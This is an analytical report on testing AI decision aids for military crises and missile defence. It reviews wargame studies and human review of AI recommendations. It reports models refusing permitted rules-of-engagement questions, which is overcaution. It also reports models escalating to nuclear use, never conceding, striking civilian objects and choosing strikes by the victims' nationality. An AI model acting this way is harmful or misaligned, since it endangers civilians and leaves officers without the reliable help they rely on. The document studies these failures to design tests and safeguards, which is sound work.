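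More data probably exist. The U.S. Air Force's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025), which invited companies to join DASH-2, set out to measure how many decision opportunities the crews and tools missed, how quickly they decided and how "accurate or error free" their decisions were. Researchers from the Air Force Research Laboratory also collected data on performance and workload during that experiment. To estimate how often response errors occurred, outsiders would need:

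- the results for every tool, with the number of problems and the number of plans for each one
- the rank that the tool gave each plan, so that bad plans at the top of the list count separately from those at the bottom
- the evaluators' definition of a valid plan, and whether they knew which plans came from AI
- the reason they rejected each plan, so that a misread target does not count as a poor choice of weapon
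- the best feasible plan for each problem, as a reference
- the plan that the crew finally chose, and what happened when they carried it out in the simulation
- separate results for defensive tasks

The last item could make a large difference. Suppose a tool wrote 100 plans, 90 for strikes and ten for defence. If all the strike plans were valid but three of the defensive ones were not, the tool would score 97% overall even though 30% of its defensive plans were invalid.

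## Do language models recommend responses that are too aggressive?

In simulated crises, some language models readily escalate, even to using nuclear weapons. Others hold back, and the same model can do either depending on the scenario. Establishing whether a model is too aggressive is harder, because people seldom agree on the right response.

Crisis simulations are useful for studying response errors because they describe the situation in words. If the text states that a rival has moved troops to the border, the model does not have to detect or identify them, and researchers simply record which response it chooses. This resembles a fixed-identification test, except that there is usually no reference plan to compare the response with.

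### Experiments from 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat, make decisions for invented nations. All five escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. According to a summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare.

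*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a game where a US carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Players advise the president on rules of engagement and other responses. The human players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, with 80 simulated games for each version of the set-up.

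The models were more aggressive than the experts in some ways and less aggressive in others. All three were more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let a new AI weapon choose targets automatically. The models also failed to reflect differences between people, since describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the results.

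In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) repeatedly gave five models the same crisis and let them answer in their own words. The answers differed in substance, not just in phrasing. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most. Answers varied less when the models had to respond to a specific incident, perhaps because there were fewer reasonable options.

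Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results are no guide to how often current ones escalate.

### Results for newer models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets on or near a battlefield. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

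The game also included accidents, in which the software replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one. The results list two all-out nuclear wars under GPT-5.2, but both times the model had chosen a lesser action and an accident escalated it. Only Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war deliberately, in one game. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, so they may also account for some of the tactical nuclear use.

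*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much less nuclear use. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to recommend a course of action to a named country. In 76 of the 151 scenarios, the model chose how far to escalate from five options, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 responses across all the scenarios.

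Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to the escalation questions. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often. The share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from counting games instead of answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 32 choices. If each choice independently had a 2% chance of involving nuclear use, about 48% of games would include it (1 − 0.98^32). Payne's figure is twice that, so the models or the design of the game probably explain the rest.

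How aggressively language models act may depend heavily on their goals. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The AI players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. Each version had only a few runs, so this explanation is promising but not established. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also describes simulations in which escalation often stayed limited, and the most common outcomes included stalemates and pauses.

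A model's explanation of its choices is weak evidence that those choices are restrained. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, on four crisis exercises written for students. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, yet every model chose significantly more severe actions in the second round than in the first. The exercises may explain part of this rise, since the wildfire exercise had no second round.

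### Inconsistent answers

In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts. At least one run differed on the other 57%, which does not mean that the models were wrong on those prompts. A model that gives its most common answer 85% of the time would give it in all five runs only about 44% of the time (0.85^5).

More worryingly, 24% of the prompts produced a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. This share ranged from 13% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 42% for DeepSeek-V3.2. If the two recommendations have different expected losses, the one with the higher expected loss is a response error, even if nobody knows which one that is. Testers can therefore use inconsistency to find evidence of response errors without a reference answer.

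A model can be consistent and still be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, and it chose no escalation most often, in 58% of its answers. But it also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

A model's recommendations can also depend on which country it is advising. Across the eight models, Jensen and colleagues found that 31% of answers recommended a nuclear option when the model was advising North Korea, compared with 10% for the United States. Some of this difference may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear policies.

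An informal test of a newer model is harder to explain that way. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026), an enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and only a strike that would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side can stop it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose to strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none of 32 when they were American. The two options are equally bad if only the number of deaths counts, so neither choice is a response error. But if nationality should not matter, the model fails the stability test. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same generation, did not show this pattern.

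### Three yardsticks

Testers can calculate excess loss only if they can put a value on each outcome. They might agree on the value of a tanker that a warship is escorting, but people disagree about how to weigh territory, reputation and the risk of nuclear war in a national crisis. Researchers have therefore judged models' choices by whether they match what people chose, whether the rules allow them and how the simulated crisis ended.

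Lamparth and colleagues compared the models' choices with those of experts. Of the 21 actions in their game, GPT-3.5 chose 16 at rates that did not differ significantly from the experts', compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 would therefore rank best by this measure, although it was more likely than the other two to fire at Chinese vessels. The researchers designed the game to have no best action, so a difference from the experts is not necessarily an error.

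Solopova and colleagues compared models with students instead. The models made the same choice as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, about the same as the models did in the second round. But each human answer came from a single group of students, and another group might have chosen differently.

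Some questions have clearer answers because rules cover them. For *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 519 multiple-choice questions based on US documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. They tested 21 models, most of them old or small by late 2026. Average accuracy ranged from 81% for Mistral 7B to 95% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0.

Language models may choose attacks that the law of war forbids, even if they have learned that law. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 choose targets in 90 simulated conflicts. All three sometimes attacked civilian objects, which is illegal. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5.

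Rules can rule out some responses, but they often permit several others without ranking them. Rules also differ between countries. A nuclear threat that fits Pakistan's policy of deterring conventional attacks might conflict with China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

The outcome of the crisis is the third yardstick, and it can reverse the verdict. In Payne's experiment, GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in scenarios with a deadline. Suppose the rules had forbidden nuclear use:

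| | Open-ended games | Games with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons | In 17% of games | In every game |
| Its record against the other models | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses |
| Verdict under the rules | Mostly good | Bad |
| Verdict by outcome | Bad | Mostly good |

No human experts played these games, so the first yardstick gives no verdict at all.

How well a response scores when judged by its outcome also depends on how the game defines winning. GPT-5.2 appears to have won both of the games in which accidents turned its choices into all-out nuclear war. A score that counted deaths against the player would probably have treated both games as disasters. The outcome also depends on the opponent. When GPT-5.2 played itself in one open-ended scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as raising its alert level. GPT-5.2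 was just as cautious in open-ended games against Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and it lost all of them.

### Objections to the simulations

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object that games between language models provide data about the models, not about how people behave in a crisis. They also suspect that the models escalate because their training texts contain far more about threats and resolve than about ending wars or accepting defeat.

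Their main objection matters less for choosing a decision aid than for predicting a real war, because a buyer needs to know how the model behaves, not how people would. If the training texts do cause escalation, that is a reason to test the aid, since it may have learned from the same texts.

The artificial settings are a more serious problem, because a model might treat an invented crisis as a game to win and behave differently in a real headquarters. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, sensibly argues that wargames can expose failures in a model, but that good behaviour in a wargame does not establish that the model is safe to use.

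Jensen and colleagues tested whether the wording of the prompt affected the results by adding sentences that described the crisis as a threat to the country's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option. The share of nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, and did not change significantly for the other five models. Critics can argue that the results reflect the wording, but this sensitivity would also be a fault in a decision aid, because frightened officers may describe the same attack in more alarming words.

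The list of options can influence the answer too. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all the topics, most of the alternatives the models proposed resembled one of the listed options, often with conditions attached.

Another objection is that Payne's models played heads of state, whereas an aid only advises. Models may well be more cautious as advisers, and those that advised in Jensen and colleagues' study recommended nuclear use far less often. But the two studies differ in many other ways, so to isolate the effect of the role, researchers would need to give the same model the same crisis in both roles.

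### When holding back is the error

The crew of the *Stark* identified an Iraqi fighter but prepared too late. An aid that recommended waiting in that situation would have made a response error, but it would have scored perfectly on a test that counts only aggressive actions.

Suppose testers write 100 crisis scenarios. The best response is to fire in 50 of them and to hold fire in the other 50. Model A recommends firing in 45 of the first group and 20 of the second, for a total of 65. Model B recommends firing in 20 of the first and five of the second, for a total of 25. A simple count of these recommendations therefore makes Model B look safer.

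If a model loses 100 points each time it fails to fire when necessary and 10 each time it fires needlessly, Model A loses 700 points in total and Model B loses 3,050. But if a needless shot could start a war and the penalty for it is 500 points, Model A loses 10,500 and Model B loses 5,500. To decide which model is better, testers need the rate of each kind of mistake and a penalty for each.

Few of the published tests can show whether a model was too cautious. Jensen and colleagues did not define a right answer, so they can't tell whether the 58% of answers in which Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview recommended no escalation were wise or too passive. In the game by Lamparth and colleagues, holding fire might be too cautious if the militia vessels were about to attack, but the game has no best action to judge it against. Payne's games can show that restraint led to defeat, though only against those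 opponents and under those rules for winning.

Johns and colleagues measured one kind of inaction by counting every refusal to answer as a failure. Even the worst model, Qwen 3 Next 80B, refused only 1.7% of questions. But Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B refused some questions about when a crew may fire, apparently because words such as "engage" triggered their safety training. An aid that did this during an attack would leave the officer to plan alone. A mistaken recommendation to wait may be harder to notice than a refusal, because it can look like good judgement when stated confidently.

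### What carries over to missile defence

The nuclear percentages do not apply to an aid that recommends interceptors. Choosing between two interceptors is unlike choosing whether to threaten a nuclear strike, and shooting down an incoming missile usually escalates a crisis less than attacking the country that launched it. Testers can calculate expected loss from kill probabilities and asset values, which is a better standard than any of the three above. An optimiser is not trained on books about nuclear strategy, but the wrong values can still make it too aggressive.

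The simulations are more relevant when a defensive aid recommends something with political consequences, such as bombing a launch site or firing at an aircraft that has not attacked. The game by Lamparth and colleagues is the closest match because its players recommend rules of engagement for a naval force, but its models are from 2024 or earlier. The Air Force trials do not show whether the models' plans were too aggressive, because the Air Force has not published why evaluators rejected plans.

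The deadline in Payne's games was the final turn, after which a losing side had no chance to recover. It did not limit how long the model could think, so GPT-5.2's behaviour near the deadline may not show how it would act in missile defence, where every decision has a time limit. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change in its behaviour.

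A defensive aid may be more consistent than the models in the crisis studies, since Shrivastava and colleagues found more consistent answers when the problem was narrower. Inconsistency and sensitivity to wording are also easier to check in a defensive aid. Testers could give it the same missile attack many times, with and without a sentence stating that the ship's survival is at stake, while keeping the threats, weapons and asset values the same. If the extra sentence made the aid recommend five interceptors where two were enough, the wording alone would have caused a response error.

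## Can human review and automatic checks stop a bad recommendation?

An officer who receives a bad recommendation has to notice that it is bad, find a better plan and give the new order in time. A plan that uses the wrong interceptor can look just as sensible as one that uses the right one, and the screen may not show the alternatives. If an officer has an 80% chance of completing each step once the previous one has succeeded, the officer will stop only about half of bad recommendations (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%).

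Automatic checks can do some of this work faster, but they catch only the errors that their designers anticipated.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. An officer might approve a bad plan because the aid recommended it, or fail to act because the aid gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the *Vincennes* as an example. By its account, the ship's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

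*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that how often an officer agrees with an aid doesn't show whether the officer accepts too many bad recommendations or rejects too many good ones. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are good and ten are bad. An officer who rejects six bad ones and nine good ones agrees with the aid 85% of the time. An officer who accepts all ten bad ones and rejects 15 good ones has the same agreement rate. Testers therefore have to count accepted bad recommendations and rejected good ones separately.

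Rejecting good advice can cancel out the benefit of review. Suppose an officer loses 40 points by accepting a bad recommendation and 20 by replacing a good one with their own plan. With no review, the ten bad recommendations lead to a loss of 400 points. The officer who rejects six bad ones and nine good ones reduces the loss to 340 points (4 × 40 + 9 × 20).

Suppose engineers improve the aid so that only three recommendations in 100 are bad, and the officer still rejects 60% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Review then raises the average cost from 120 points to about 242. But if following each bad recommendation would shoot down an airliner and cost 1,000 points, review would cut the total from 3,000 to about 1,400. Whether review helps therefore depends on how bad the worst errors are, as well as how common they are.

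### Experiments with wrong recommendations

The experiment closest to this problem is Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (2007). *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007) describes how it worked. Eighteen participants saw a map with the enemy and friendly units already marked. They had to pick the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. Because the map identified every unit, the task tested threat evaluation and the choice of response.

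The participants used four kinds of aid:

- An information aid listed the possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them.
- A recommendation aid ranked all the pairings.
- Another recommendation aid showed only the top three.
- The last showed only the best one.

The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. When the aids were right, participants made more accurate decisions, and the recommendation aids helped more than the information aid. The aid that showed only the best pairing helped most. Correct recommendations also made decisions significantly faster.

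When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three recommendation aids but not with the information aid. The difference was clearest at 80% reliability. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo think people rely more on an aid that is seldom wrong, so they are less prepared when it fails. Accuracy fell even when participants could see every option in ranked order, so the Air Force tools that offer a crew ten plans could have the same weakness.

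The experiment does not directly compare identification errors with response errors, because wrong information about a distance, for example, is different from a misidentified missile. In an earlier air defence experiment, Crocoll and Coury (1990) also found that wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information, but the recommendations there were about the target's identity.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) found a similar pattern among 27 pilots flying simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots performed worse than those with no aid, especially if they had the command display. Giving people information instead of commands therefore doesn't fully protect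 them from an aid's errors.

One explanation is that people with an information aid still have to compare the options themselves, whereas a recommendation can hide the underlying data and discourage them from looking for alternatives. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo therefore argue that decisions should be only moderately automated unless the aid is 100% reliable.

That standard seems too strict. Suppose a crew with a recommendation aid chooses well 95% of the time when the aid is right and 40% when it is wrong. With an information aid, the figures are 85% and 75%. The recommendation aid gives better results on average if it is right more than about 78% of the time. An information aid would still be better if the rare failures were disastrous, or if an enemy could cause them deliberately.

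### Who over-relies on AI?

Recent studies with a military setting have mostly tested identification. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft with help from either a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more experience relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most experienced. A short introduction to AI might therefore leave officers overconfident, although the survey compared different people rather than following anyone through training.

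Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its reliability better than the public's did.

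This is encouraging, but the researchers could not establish that military training was the reason. The participants also formed their own view before they saw the advice, whereas an officer defending a ship may see the aid's plan first and have only seconds to think of another. Someone good at spotting a mislabelled aircraft may still miss a poor choice of interceptor.

*The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), a statement from HFES, a professional society that studies how people work with machines, warns that sustained reliance on AI can erode the skills people need to intervene. An officer who has rarely planned a defence by hand may sense that a recommendation is wrong but be unable to produce a better one.

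### A correct override can come too late

Officers sometimes disagree with the aid's recommendation, as in the students' ballistic missile scenario. Even when the officer is right, an override may come too late to help.

Suppose the warship's aid recommends interceptor A at second 22, when B is ready and twice as likely to hit. The officer still needs four seconds to approve a plan, and the launch deadlines are unchanged.

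| What the officer does | Interceptors available for the attempts | Chance that the missile gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approves A and never corrects the mistake | A, A, A | 21.6% |
| Fires B by second 29 | B, B, B | 0.8% |
| Fires B between seconds 30 and 57 | B, B | 4% |
| Fires B between seconds 58 and 77 | B | 20% |
| Is still deciding after second 77 | None | 100% |
| Approves A, then switches to B | A, B, B | 2.4% |

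The best choice is to switch to B immediately. But if the officer cannot decide whether B is better by second 29, it is better to fire A and use B for any further shots than to delay firing. An officer who takes a minute to work out that B is better will have no time left to fire it.

Firing first makes sense here because A's only drawback is that it is a weaker weapon. If A's path would endanger a friendly ship, the officer should not launch it just to save time. Crews therefore need to know in advance which disagreements justify a delay. The aid could also show the next-best plan and let the officer choose it with one button, so the officer would not have to build a new plan during the attack.

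### Checks before the officer sees the plan

Johnson and colleagues sort safeguards for AI aids into four groups: inherently safe designs, safety reserves, ways to fail safely, and procedures for crews to follow. Several safeguards can work before a recommendation reaches the screen.

The simplest automatic check is the feasibility check described earlier, where a conventional program blocks any interceptor that cannot reach the missile in time. It would accept A even though B is better. The same program can enforce clear rules of engagement, such as a ban on firing into a certain area, but it cannot easily assess whether a response is proportionate. It can also block a good plan because of an outdated rule or a wrong range limit, so the officer needs to see why the plan was blocked.

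A second planning program can catch plans that are feasible but inferior. It plans a response to the same situation, and each program scores both plans. If one plan has a much lower expected loss, the aid can show it or alert the officer. This check could enforce the five-point limit from the STPA example.

Comparing the aid's recommendations with a second program's helps only if the two programs make different mistakes. Suppose each makes a bad recommendation 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both fail together 0.25% of the time, so the comparison exposes 95% of the aid's bad recommendations. If a shared table of kill probabilities causes four-fifths of each program's errors, the comparison exposes only about a fifth of the aid's bad recommendations.

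Writing the programs separately does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. In *An experimental evaluation of the assumption of independence in multiversion programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 people each write a version of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They ran all 27 versions on a million test cases, and the versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Two runs of the same language model are even less independent, though a large difference between their answers is still a useful warning.

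The aid can also simulate plans before recommending one, and it needs few simulations to detect a large difference between them. If a single shot with A lets the missile through 60% of the time and a single shot with B does so 20% of the time, 50 simulated attacks with each are usually enough to tell them apart. Even 1,000 with each would not reliably separate 20% from 22%, but a difference that small matters less.

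Simulation can expose problems that a simple check would miss, such as two interceptors getting in each other's way or a plan that leaves nothing for a second attack. But it will miss problems caused by anything its designers left out, such as cloud.

### Checks at the officer's screen

A plan that was good when the aid produced it can become bad while the officer is reading it. An expiry time, like the time limit the students proposed, can keep the officer from using an outdated plan. On the warship, a plan for three attempts with B would expire at second 29, and the aid would replace it with a plan for two. The aid should also withdraw a plan when something important changes, such as another ship destroying the missile. An expiry time does not help if the plan was bad from the start.

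Constant updates can also cause delay. If the aid changes its recommendation every three seconds and the officer needs four seconds to approve one, each plan will be replaced before the officer can approve it. The aid should therefore keep the existing plan until it expires or a clearly better one is available.

Showing the plan's assumptions helps when the officer has information that the aid lacks. In the Air Force's second DASH experiment, a tool could recommend an infrared weapon without accounting for clouds. If the screen had shown "assumes clear sky", a crew member might have objected. Showing an assumption would not help if nobody on the ship could check it in time, as with a kill probability.

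*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested this idea on civilian writing tasks. Participants reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts, some of which contained errors, with different prompts meant to make them think. Those who saw the plan's assumptions missed errors least often, and those who received "what if" prompts missed them most often. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant, and it was small. The result supports showing assumptions over asking hypothetical questions, but it does not establish that showing assumptions is better than showing the plan alone. The study also did not test decisions made under the threat of an approaching missile.

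The assumptions on the screen should come directly from the numbers and rules used in the calculation. If a language model writes them afterwards, they may not match the plan. CSET warns that language models can invent justifications and make users more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

When an aid is unsure, designers may want it to choose a safe default or leave the decision to the officer. In missile defence, no single default is safe, because holding fire can lead to the loss of the ship and firing can kill the passengers of an airliner. The best default is often an action that does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as warning the pilot, turning the ship or preparing a launcher. Those steps would have helped the *Stark* without committing the crew to firing.

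Leaving hard cases to people works less well if they can see the AI's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. One form of help, showing people the model's answers, raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong. The smaller increase could easily have been chance.

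The help did not make people measurably worse on the questions the model got wrong, but it did little to improve their answers there, where human review was needed most. On the warship, when the aid's recommendation is uncertain, it could first show the radar data and the available weapons, and give the recommendation only if the officer asks for it. This would take more time, and it would work only if the aid detects the uncertainty, which a learned policy may fail to do in an unfamiliar situation.

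### Necessary safeguard or formality?

Supporters of human review argue that an officer may know things that aren't in the aid's data, and that a person must be responsible for killing. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who wrote some of the AI provisions in the Senate's 2026 defence bill, as saying that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on Directive 3000.09 and co-wrote the studies of automation bias, told NOTUS that Congress could write the central role of human decisions into law.

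Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to control decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). HFES cites research showing that automation can leave the people who supervise it with a poor grasp of the situation and make them worse at intervening. It wants Congress to prohibit AI in defence and other critical uses unless developers have shown, among other things, that people can detect its errors and respond to them.

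Missile defence makes the disagreement sharper because checking takes time. Suppose the warship's officer can either approve the aid's plan in four seconds or spend another 30 seconds on a check that always reveals whether B is better than A. The check delays the first interceptor until second 56, which leaves the ship two attempts instead of three. Both use B, so the missile has a 4% chance of getting through.

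Without the check, that chance is 0.8% if the aid has recommended B, and 21.6% if it has recommended A and the officer keeps using A. The check is therefore worthwhile only if the aid recommends A more than about 15% of the time. An officer who trusts the aid and approves its recommendations quickly may be making a sensible choice, even though the approval would look like a formality to outsiders.

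The calculation changes if the object might be an airliner, because a mistaken shot could then do far more harm than a missed attempt. It also changes if the missile is further away, because a crew with ten minutes has time for a 30-second check. Johnson and colleagues similarly suggest that people should weigh the options when there is time, and that engagement decisions may need to be more automated when there is very little.

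Commanders can also decide before an attack which weapons the aid may recommend, how many interceptors to keep in reserve and when the crew may approve a plan without checking it. They have more time for these decisions than they would during an attack, and testers can try out the rules in simulated attacks. But nobody can foresee every situation, so a rule that seemed sensible when it was set may be wrong a few hours later. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which units may use an aid, and that each unit appoint an officer to record the aid's errors. Those records could show which rules need to change.

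### What US policy requires

The Pentagon last updated Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). President Trump's June 2026 order called for the next update by early September, but no new version appears to have come out by early December.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* explains that the 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. Before the update, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

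The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons, but it exempts some operator-supervised systems, including those for the local defence of crewed bases and vehicles. An automatic ship defence can therefore comply with the directive even if nobody checks each engagement.

Officials sometimes describe the policy differently. In June a Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and cited the directive. That may be current practice, but it goes further than the directive's wording. A former official whose office rewrote the directive recalled in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon had wrongly believed the 2012 version banned autonomous weapons.

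The directive contains even less about aids that only recommend. An aid that waits for approval falls outside its definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS argues that the definition should cover software that chooses targets and directs weapons by itself, as well as the drones and missiles that carry out the attack. That change would cover an aid that can act without approval, but not one that needs approval from a tired officer who always accepts its recommendations.

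In a June letter, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the updated directive would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations, and requested answers by June 26 (Gallego, 2026). The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but NOTUS reports that it does not define what that judgement must involve. Another section of the bill would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential military skills, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

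A more useful requirement would be to test officers and aids together. Testers could insert known bad recommendations into simulated attacks and measure how many the crew catches, how many good ones it rejects and how many chances to fire it loses while deciding. If a crew catches almost none of the bad ones within the time available, its approval is a weak safeguard, and the developer should not count on it in the safety analysis.
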